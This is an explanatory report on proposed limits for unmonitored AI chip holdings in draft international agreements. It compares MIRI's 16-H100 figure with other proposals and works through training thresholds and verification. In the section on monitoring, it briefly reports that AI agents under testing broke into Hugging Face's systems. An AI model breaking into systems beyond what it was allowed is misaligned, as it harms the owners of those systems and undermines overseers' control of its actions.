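# Proposed Limits on Unmonitored AI Chip Holdings in Draft International Agreements

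## What is a limit on unmonitored AI chips, and why would an agreement need one?

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training or running AI models. The companies that build the most capable models use thousands of these chips at once. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements to slow or halt the development of more powerful AI, largely by controlling the chips. Some drafts would let a person or company own a few chips, or a few hundred in the looser versions, without oversight. The unmonitored limit is the quantity above which monitoring or licensing would begin. No such agreement is in force.

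The draft with the fullest reasoning is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Its account of how a chip limit works is useful even to readers who reject that aim, because milder agreements face the same problem of checking compliance.

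### Why a rule about training needs a rule about chips

Scher and colleagues would prefer to prohibit dangerous abilities in AI models directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and after training the dangerous model may already exist. They therefore use the size of the training run as a proxy. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models.

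A ban on training runs above a certain size is hard to check because the runs take place inside buildings, on machines that may look the same whatever they are computing, and the governments concerned do not trust one another. Outsiders can track the chips more easily. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the MIRI draft, explains that AI chips are specialised, expensive physical objects made by only a few factories (he estimates that about three produce the main processing component, but calls this speculative). Inspectors can tell whether anybody is conducting a forbidden run if they know where the chips are and what they are running, but they need the locations first.

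Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips are worth tracking down even if new production will soon dwarf the old stock, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total. This seems right, but it assumes that the old stock is large enough to train something dangerous by itself. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because each side would suspect the other of holding chips back.

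Some quantities of chips are too small to matter for large training runs, so registering and inspecting them would cost money and reduce privacy for little gain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this kind of exclusion: inspectors confirm the number and type of chips at a site, then exclude the site from further monitoring if it is incapable of large training. The paper also identifies a weakness in this approach. Better methods for spreading one training run across many sites could make small clusters useful in combination, so a site that looks harmless by itself might not be.

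### A training threshold, an unmonitored limit and an absolute ceiling

People often run together three different rules, partly because writers use the word "threshold" for more than one of them.

A training threshold applies to an activity. It is the total amount of computation above which a training run needs monitoring or is prohibited. The MIRI draft sets two thresholds for new models. Developers could train without approval below 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros). Runs above that would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal unless the coalition's technical body granted an exception. For post-training, which is further training of an already trained model, the ban would start lower, at 10²³.

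A limit on unmonitored AI chips is the largest holding of chips that someone can own without oversight, whatever they use it for. The MIRI draft sets this limit at the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. MIRI calls a larger set a "covered chip cluster", which would be legal to own if it were kept in a declared and monitored facility. The largest data centres could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models.

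An absolute ceiling is a limit that nobody may exceed, even with a licence. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) proposes that an international agency and the signatory states agree on such ceilings for computation, with legal force in each country. Separate safety standards could then apply to AI systems that exceed a lower threshold but stay under the ceiling.

Someone who mistakes "16 chips" for an absolute ceiling will conclude that MIRI wants to abolish data centres, when the number only marks where inspection starts. The technical literature does not always clear up this confusion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares enforcement measures in eight proposals, defines a "compute threshold" as the quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible, and allows it to be either a total amount or a speed. That definition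 suits the paper's purpose, but a total describes a training run and a speed describes a set of chips, so converting between them takes some arithmetic.

### The units, and the formula that connects them

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip calculates.

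Chips vary widely in speed, so the drafts need a common unit. MIRI uses the H100-equivalent, which is the speed of one NVIDIA H100 SXM: 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A chip rated at twice that speed counts as two, though memory and the number format complicate the conversion. The 16 H100s in MIRI's limit cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 1,000 at that price would have cost about $31 million. According to Scher, one H100 draws about as much electricity as an average home.

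A cluster is a set of chips connected so that they can work on one task. Large training runs depend on these connections because each group of chips processes its own share of the data and repeatedly exchanges updates with the others. Running a finished model requires far less communication between groups.

The last quantity is utilisation. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a real run achieves only a share of the nominal speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. The time a run takes is then:

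**time = training FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)**

At 50 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take about 23 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so together the chips perform 1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.5, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁷, operations per second and finish the run in about 2 million seconds. With half as many chips, or half the utilisation, the run would take 47 days. With 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, it would take 12 days.

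Over a full year, the same 1,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's draft gives for training gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. An agreement that banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP but left holdings of 1,000 chips unmonitored would therefore be nearly useless, since any such holder could exceed the threshold in under a month. If the threshold were 10²⁷ FLOP, the same holder would need 64 years. Judging whether a chip limit is high or low therefore requires knowing the training threshold and estimating how long a violator could keep going before anyone noticed.

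### What monitoring would involve

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to bring its covered clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would have continuing physical access. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider tolerable because cloud customers already work that way. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only MIRI's would gather the chips into monitored facilities.

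Inspectors must know not only where a chip is but also whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. Scher lists several ways to find out. The owner could declare what work the chips did, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it elsewhere to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups can serve users but cannot efficiently exchange the updates that a large training run needs. Chips could one day report what they compute, but Scher and colleagues expect that such reporting will need two to five more years of development before it could withstand a capable government, so their plan begins with people on site. Scher calls the whole field early-stage. Where no method gives enough assurance, MIRI's draft falls back on switching the chips off and continuing to verify that they stay off.

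Scher said in August 2025 that the split between training and running models suits a world in which nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, which was the case as far as he knew. If dangerous models already exist, he said, running them is also a hazard, and the line has to be drawn elsewhere. The assumption that none exist has looked weaker since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, 2026). The incident doesn't show that today's models could cause the kind of catastrophe MIRI has in mind. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on running models would be more invasive, and an unmonitored limit derived only from training times would not be enough to justify them.

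### Why the number is hard to choose

A high limit keeps costs and disruption low because it exempts universities and small companies and leaves inspectors with a short list of large buildings. But the permitted holding, or a few such holdings used together, may be enough to train the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent. Nobody knows how much training that would take. Scher and colleagues argue for conservative thresholds because of this uncertainty, since they think setting them too high could be an irreversible mistake.

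A low limit closes that gap but creates other problems. More people have to declare their chips, including more who have no interest in building frontier AI. The authorities also have to find much smaller holdings. MIRI estimates that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from being misused, keeping new chips from leaking out, and finding hidden chips, and they argue that finding hidden chips becomes intractable first as the limit falls.

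The smallest limit that governments can enforce might still be large enough to be dangerous. Earlier arms control agreements sometimes dealt with this kind of problem by giving up part of their goal. For example, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. MIRI instead accepts a limit that it expects to be challenging to enforce.

### Where governments stand

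Researchers at MIRI wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and they added a staged version that would start with transparency and confidence-building. As of early December 2026, governments have agreed to talk. In September, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel was not yet operational in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but he mentioned no limit on training or chips.

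Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how that would work or who would monitor it. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of them. Washington had meanwhile tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Those export controls are one country's rules about who may buy or rent its technology, unlike a limit that both countries accept on their own holdings.

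In September, 22 political leaders called on the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards for AI and verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to the Tribune. Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in December 2026, wants an AI "pact" at the summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek outlet Enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, few people know what form the pact would take, and it would need the approval of both Washington and Beijing.

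## Which limits have been proposed, and what reasons were given?

Very few people have proposed a specific number of AI chips that someone could hold unmonitored. The published figures range from eight H100s to about 1,000, though the highest is, on a close reading, part of a rule about AI models rather than chips. Other proposals give no number, but they aren't always more lenient toward small owners.

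### Eight chips, and the argument from unequal costs

The lowest figure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a response to a reader objection on the book's website, they agree that they are advocating this control and suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s.

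They admit that if the limit is too low, a few people who could otherwise have spent at least $270,000 on nine chips will struggle to make progress on interesting projects. But they argue that if it is too high, everyone will die, so humanity should not try to find out exactly how large a data centre can get before it becomes risky.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a chip limit to remain adequate, so they want a ban on research as well. Even if governments banned new models and huge new data centres, people could study existing models, learn something about how intelligence works and use it to design algorithms that need less computing power.

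The argument from unequal costs doesn't depend on 100 chips probably being dangerous. Suppose that lowering the limit from 100 chips to eight cost the world $10 billion a year in lost research (an invented figure). If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, which is low by the standards of most governments, extinction would cost $8 × 10¹⁵. The lower limit would then be worth having if it cut the yearly probability of extinction by more than 10¹⁰ / (8 × 10¹⁵), or about one in 800,000.

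That sum depends on the change in probability between the two limits. Lowering the limit from 100 chips to eight gains nothing if 100 chips cannot train anything dangerous, and little if eight already can. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no estimate of how the danger rises with the number of chips, and the evidence for making one is poor. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) describes how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Other researchers attribute such jumps to the way people score the tests. If abilities do arrive suddenly, nobody can predict how the danger rises with the number of chips, which is a reason for caution but not for any particular limit.

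The argument therefore doesn't justify eight in particular. The same reasoning favours four chips over eight, and none over four. It stops favouring a lower limit only when the added burden outweighs the risk removed, and nobody has the estimate needed to find that point. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero would justify confiscating gaming computers too. Yudkowsky and Soares don't go that far, and their "(say)" suggests that they meant eight as an example. They may have chosen it because NVIDIA's standard H100 server holds eight chips, but they don't give that as a reason.

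I think a critic could fairly say that a more serious problem is the assumption that a low limit puts only hobbies and research at risk.

The LessWrong essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk* argues that control on the proposed scale would intrude on everyone's privacy and freedom. Its author, who reports a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to stop only the dangerous uses of AI chips and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

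This objection also has a practical version. Governments might sign an agreement with a limit of 100 chips but refuse one with a limit of eight. Or they might sign the stricter one and fail to enforce it, since hidden clusters become harder to find as the limit falls. In either case the lower limit could raise the probability of extinction, so the risk that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in favor of a low limit would also count against it.

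### Around 100 chips

MIRI's draft agreement has the next limit, 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues also prefer to err on the low side. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) has much higher limits. It is a plan based on the assumption that AI could cause human extinction, and is intended to solve the problem for at least 20 years. According to the comparison table in Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require a licence for computing speeds above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹. At 16-bit precision, those thresholds are equivalent to about 101 and 10,100 H100s.

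*A Narrow Path* is stricter on large companies because of its ceiling than MIRI's draft, which sets no ceiling for monitored sites. MIRI's draft is stricter on small owners.

*A Narrow Path* would require a licence for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more and ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. It sets no FLOP threshold for post-training and would instead require developers to get a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable. This avoids a difficult calculation but requires someone to judge what counts as more capable.

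Running at full speed for the 20 years that the plan is meant to cover, 101 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is far below the ban threshold of 10²⁷ but six times the amount that needs a licence. The chip limit therefore fits the 20-year aim if the relevant threshold is the ban, and if better methods don't make smaller runs dangerous during that period.

Miotti's earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have banned AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those above 10²¹. States would have reported the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the treaty gave no number for "large". Miotti expected yearly reviews to lower the thresholds as methods improved. Instead, *A Narrow Path* sets the threshold for a ban 1,000 times higher and the threshold for regulation 10,000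 times higher.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2023 treaty would have outlawed the model, while *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for it.

### A figure of 1,000 chips that limits models

Koopmanschap and Barten describe Aguirre's plan as requiring a licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,010 H100-equivalents) and setting a prohibition above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 101,000). But in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre would require developers to report the computation used by any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in operation. He proposes licensing separately, in tiers based on a model's capability.

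His absolute ceilings also apply to the computation a model performs. No AI output could take more than 10²⁷ FLOP to produce, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Someone could therefore own 200,000 H100s without breaking either rule, provided that no single system used too many of them at once. Under MIRI's proposal, a collection of 17 H100s would be subject to inspection.

Aguirre's 10²⁷ limit also covers more than one training run, which makes it somewhat stricter than the same figure applied to a single run. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* counts the computation used to prepare the data, train and fine-tune the model, and produce the output. If another AI model supplied some of the data, its computation counts too, and the count goes back to the point where a human significantly changed the material.

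Aguirre chose to limit computation because authorities can measure and verify it, although he calls it a very imperfect proxy for what a model can do. He wants the limits to affect only a few large companies and fairly large clusters. He also describes ways to build limits into the chips, such as a list of the other chips each one may connect to. This would cap the size of a working cluster but not the total number of chips anyone could hold.

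He acknowledges that as chips get faster, a fixed limit on computing speed will cover smaller clusters and eventually single chips, while better algorithms may require a lower limit or make computation largely irrelevant. He also concedes that unless the cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt civilisation. He intends the cap mainly to prevent runaway superintelligence and relies on other laws for the rest, including strict liability for developers whose systems combine high capability, autonomy and generality. This explains much of the difference between his limit and Yudkowsky and Soares's, since a chip limit can be looser when it isn't the main protection.

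### Designs with no number for small holders

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could halt training above a chosen threshold, but sets no limit on chip holdings. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote that paper, and Barten credit it with a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, but it mentions 10²⁵ only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. An expert panel would choose the threshold and could lower it whenever a new model matched the performance of earlier ones with less computation.

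A plan with no holdings limit can still track small owners. Al Ramiah and colleagues want manufacturers to register every high-performance AI chip, and a central database to record its ownership and location for the rest of its life. Under one of their options, called offline licensing, each chip could perform a fixed amount of computation, after which it would stop or slow down severely until its owner obtained a new licence. A laboratory with only four such chips would have nothing to declare under MIRI's draft, but its chips would still be in this database.

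The same is true of Plan A, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) summarises it. Chip factories, buyers of AI chips and the data centres that house them would register with their government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell their chips. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely. The purpose is to let both countries know where all the chips are, so that neither has to trust the other.

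Alexander mentions no exemption for someone who buys only a few AI chips. The plan distinguishes between kinds of hardware, and it does not restrict today's phones and laptops because training one frontier model would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world. If production of consumer devices were on track to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or require the devices to use chips that cannot train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

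Astral Codex Ten answers privacy objections to chip control by comparing it to drug regulation. The United States already requires the factories and pharmacies that handle drugs such as Xanax to register and undergo inspection, and few people would say that this created a surveillance state. The comparison works well for a handful of chip factories and large data centres, but less well for a limit of eight chips, because the authorities would have to find out what individuals and small laboratories keep in their own buildings.

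In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a narrower measure, a temporary pause on industrial-scale computing hardware. The pause would spare small holders and, because it would be temporary, would not need a permanent rule about how much hardware people may own. It would still need a definition of "industrial-scale", which means choosing a limit, though a much higher one.

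The closest thing to a government precedent is a reporting rule in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The rule did not prohibit anything, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. Pistillo and colleagues note that the rule had a much lower training threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so even this lenient rule used different thresholds for different dangers.

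### The proposals compared

The conversions below assume 16-bit precision.

| Proposal | Date | Unmonitored limit | Absolute ceiling | Training thresholds | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, If Anyone Builds It | 2025 | 8 H100s | None given | None given | A low limit hampers a few projects; a high one could kill everyone |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 2025 | 16 H100s | None for monitored sites | Approval from 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Setting the limit too high could be irreversible |
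| *A Narrow Path* | 2025 | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 101 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,100 H100s) | Licence from 10²⁵ FLOP; ban above 10²⁷ | Solve the problem of extinction risk for at least 20 years |
| Aguirre | 2025 | None on holdings; reports on models above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,010 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for one AI system (about 101,000 H100s) | Reports from 10²⁵ FLOP; cap at 10²⁷ | Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, but authorities can measure it |
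| Miotti | 2023 | None; states report "large concentrations" | None | Regulation from 10²¹ FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | None; tracking of every high-performance chip | None | 10²⁵ FLOP cited as an example | Stop dangerous models before anyone trains them |
| Plan A, in Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | None; buyers of AI chips register | A shared ceiling that rises over time | No figure in the summary | Let the US and China verify each other's compliance |
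| Buterin | 2025 | None | Temporary pause on industrial-scale hardware | None | Gain time |
| Executive Order 14110 | 2023, revoked 2025 | Reports above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 101,000 H100s) | None | Reports above 10²⁶ operations | Some models may pose serious security risks |

### How much of the disagreement is about training size?

Most of the difference between the proposed limits of 16 and 101 chips comes from the different sizes of training run they are meant to guard against. The times below assume that the chips run at full nominal speed. At 50 percent utilisation, the times would double.

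| Holding | Training run | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.0 years |
| 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 101 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,010 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 116 days |

Yudkowsky and Soares give no training threshold, so their row uses MIRI's. Under that assumption, all three of the stricter limits would delay someone by two to four years. If Scher and colleagues had been worried about training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and kept the two-year delay, their limit would have been 160 H100s, higher than the limit in *A Narrow Path*. If *A Narrow Path* had started from 10²⁴ FLOP, its limit would have been 10 H100s.

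This comparison uses the ban in MIRI's draft but the licensing line in *A Narrow Path*, and a defender of either draft might object. Measured against its own ban of 10²⁷ FLOP, *A Narrow Path* sets an extremely cautious chip limit, since 101 H100s would need 317 years to reach that threshold. But a limit on unmonitored chips is meant to stop people from secretly doing what requires permission, so the licensing line seems the fairer test for that plan. MIRI's draft does worse on the same test, because 16 chips could pass its approval line of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

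*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre differ for another reason, which is that their rules have different purposes. Both use 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, but Aguirre's speed thresholds are ten times higher, which cuts the time needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP from 3.2 years to 116 days. His figure sets the point at which companies start filing reports on their models, and he didn't design it to delay someone who is training in secret.

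In the stricter drafts, the argument for chip limits depends largely on which training runs are dangerous, and existing models have strongly influenced views on that question. Pistillo and colleagues observe that some policies set the threshold at the level of current leading models, as the European Union did with 10²⁵ FLOP, while others set it at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ to cover only future models. They consider lower thresholds unwarranted for now, since smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks when they wrote and more than 200 models had already passed 10²³. This approach is sensible for a reporting rule, which a regulator can tighten if a model proves more dangerous than expected, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first such model could leave no chance to correct the rule.

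## How did MIRI arrive at 16 H100-equivalents?

MIRI published its reasons for the number 16 twice in 2025, first in the notes to a draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and then almost word for word in a November report by Scher and colleagues. The report's 2026 conference version kept the same limit and training thresholds. No other proposal for an unmonitored limit comes with a comparable public calculation. The draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says in its introduction that many of its numbers are the drafters' best guess and that readers should treat them only as guesses.

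MIRI's agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the limit of 16 was calculated by working back from that threshold to a number of chips. Explaining the limit therefore requires first explaining why MIRI chose the threshold.

### Why training would stop at 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by looking at existing models. They estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, built by the same company, took about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The largest new model allowed under the agreement would use between a fifth and a third as much training computation as these three. Scher and colleagues expect models within this limit to be safe if developers train them with 2025 methods, and they want a safety margin in case the methods improve.

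The comparison is fairly good evidence that 10²⁴ FLOP was a safe amount in 2025, since people were already using models trained with several times more and no catastrophe had followed. It doesn't help with the harder question of how much higher the threshold could safely go.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that existing research can't settle that question either. AI companies forecast the results of large training runs with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training grows. Setting a threshold this way would require knowing what level of prediction error corresponds to a dangerous ability, such as doing AI research without human help, and nobody has a reliable way to work that out. Scaling laws also depend on methods and data staying the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI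 thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt froze both. In that case, negotiators would have to pick the number before anyone could properly justify it.

MIRI calls the threshold a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods and data available when the agreement starts. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. That is a good argument for setting the limit well below the largest training runs, which had reached about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2025. But the analogy doesn't help in choosing between 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, since all three would count as braking hard.

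The threshold is less strict than the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 suggests, because MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after the time of writing. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match a 2025 model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two. The two-year figure is larger than the total for gpt-oss-120B, so the room for improvement could be gone by the time the agreement took effect.

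MIRI also considered the threshold's purpose. Someone worried about job losses might want to stop any model from surpassing those that already exist. MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence, so it could in principle allow new models somewhat better than today's. It still recommends staying below the current frontier because it doesn't know how much improvement would be too much.

The resulting ban starts far below the thresholds at which existing laws impose special duties, which are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that this is too severe by citing arms control precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. MIRI's agreement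 would be less severe than either treaty in one respect, since people could keep using every model that already existed.

### The two lower thresholds

Developers would need approval for training runs starting at 10²² FLOP. Models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless, and Scher and colleagues chose the threshold partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Inspectors would check that larger runs used only techniques from an approved list. They could also test the resulting models to learn whether methods were improving despite the agreement's ban on research.

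The number stayed the same between the two versions, but approval became harder to get. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a developer could go ahead if the international agency hadn't responded within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. The November version requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

Post-training has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP because of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights (the internal numbers needed to run a copy) for many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using those copies, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop people from heavily modifying them. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

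This explains why post-training needs a separate limit, but not why the limit should be 10²³ rather than, say, 3 × 10²². Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten examined, only MIRI's sets a numerical limit on post-training, so the others provide no figure to compare it with.

### From 10²⁴ FLOP to 16 chips

Scher and colleagues assume that a violator trains with 8-bit numbers and achieves 50 percent utilisation. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, so 16 of them deliver:

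**16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s**

Dividing 10²² FLOP by this speed gives about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take 100 times as long, or two years. Scher and colleagues conclude that people could feasibly reach the approval threshold with undeclared chips, but reaching the prohibited level would be "somewhat impractical".

Both assumptions favour the violator. Under the draft's counting rule, an 8-bit operation counts as much toward the permitted total as a 16-bit one, so a developer using 8-bit numbers reaches the threshold twice as fast. With 16-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the run would last four years, and lower utilisation would make it longer.

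On MIRI's assumptions, a single H100 would take 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen chips would take two years, 32 chips one year, and 64 chips six months. Once the training threshold is fixed, the limit on the number of chips therefore determines how long a violator would need to reach it.

MIRI justifies the two-year figure by saying that such a run would be unprecedentedly long and "might be detected", but adds little more in either of its texts. To justify the figure more fully, it would need to estimate how quickly the authorities would find a cluster of 16 chips and how long a determined government would wait. Today a two-year run would usually be a bad plan, because better chips and methods would overtake it before it finished. But the agreement is meant to slow those improvements, which would make a long run more sensible than it is now.

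The chip limit gives the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP almost no protection. MIRI understandably accepts this, because keeping a violator from reaching 10²² FLOP in two years would require a limit of about a sixth of one H100, which some gaming computers would exceed. Scher and colleagues also defend the threshold on the grounds that a run of that size would take 16 H100s about a week, which is more than a hobbyist would do by mistake. They then defend the 16-chip limit partly by saying that it works well with the 10²² threshold, so the two numbers fit together but neither is independent support for the other.

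### The post-training ban is much easier to break

Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 chips would need to reach 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not the 10²³ limit on post-training. On their assumptions, that would take 73 days. The table applies the same assumptions to other holdings.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP (approval required) | 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on all training) |
|---|---|---|---|
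| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

A ten-week run has precedent and is practical. To give the post-training rule the same two-year protection, MIRI would have to set the limit at 1.6 H100s. Even if MIRI cut the limit to eight chips, the lower figure it keeps in reserve, a violator could still pass 10²³ FLOP in under five months.

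The gap matters because the chip limit is weakest against violators who start with the most capable models. Training a new model from scratch on 16 chips for 73 days uses a tenth of the computation that MIRI considers safe. A violator could instead spend those 73 days further training a published model that may already have been trained with several times 10²⁴ FLOP.

Whether this is dangerous depends on how much 10²³ FLOP of post-training can add to an existing model. MIRI says researchers poorly understand the effect of post-training. Scher and colleagues worry in particular that an invention that makes much better use of fine-tuning might arrive with little warning. The memory of 16 chips reduces the risk somewhat by restricting which models their owner can modify. The draft would have to rely mostly on other measures to prevent illegal post-training. Its training prohibitions apply to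 any number of chips, it asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and it protects whistleblowers.

A related problem affects MIRI's second gamble, which concerns secret research after the agreement begins. MIRI says it is betting that no illicit improvement in methods or data would let anyone build a superintelligence with 10²² FLOP, because above that level inspectors would see which methods a developer was using. That reasoning holds for developers who declare their runs, but an undeclared set of 16 chips could perform 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, 50 times the amount in the bet, with no inspector checking the methods. MIRI acknowledges that unmonitored chips would remain a problem and mentions large covert clusters in particular, but the same problem arises with holdings that the agreement permits.

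### Hobbyists, enforcement and the research ban

MIRI's choice of 16 chips over eight must depend on its other criteria as well as this calculation, since eight chips would give twice the delay.

One criterion is that the limit should not affect ordinary people. Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old gaming consoles. This criterion may rule out a limit of one chip, but it doesn't favour 16 over eight, because eight H100s cost about $250,000 and hardly any hobbyists own that many either.

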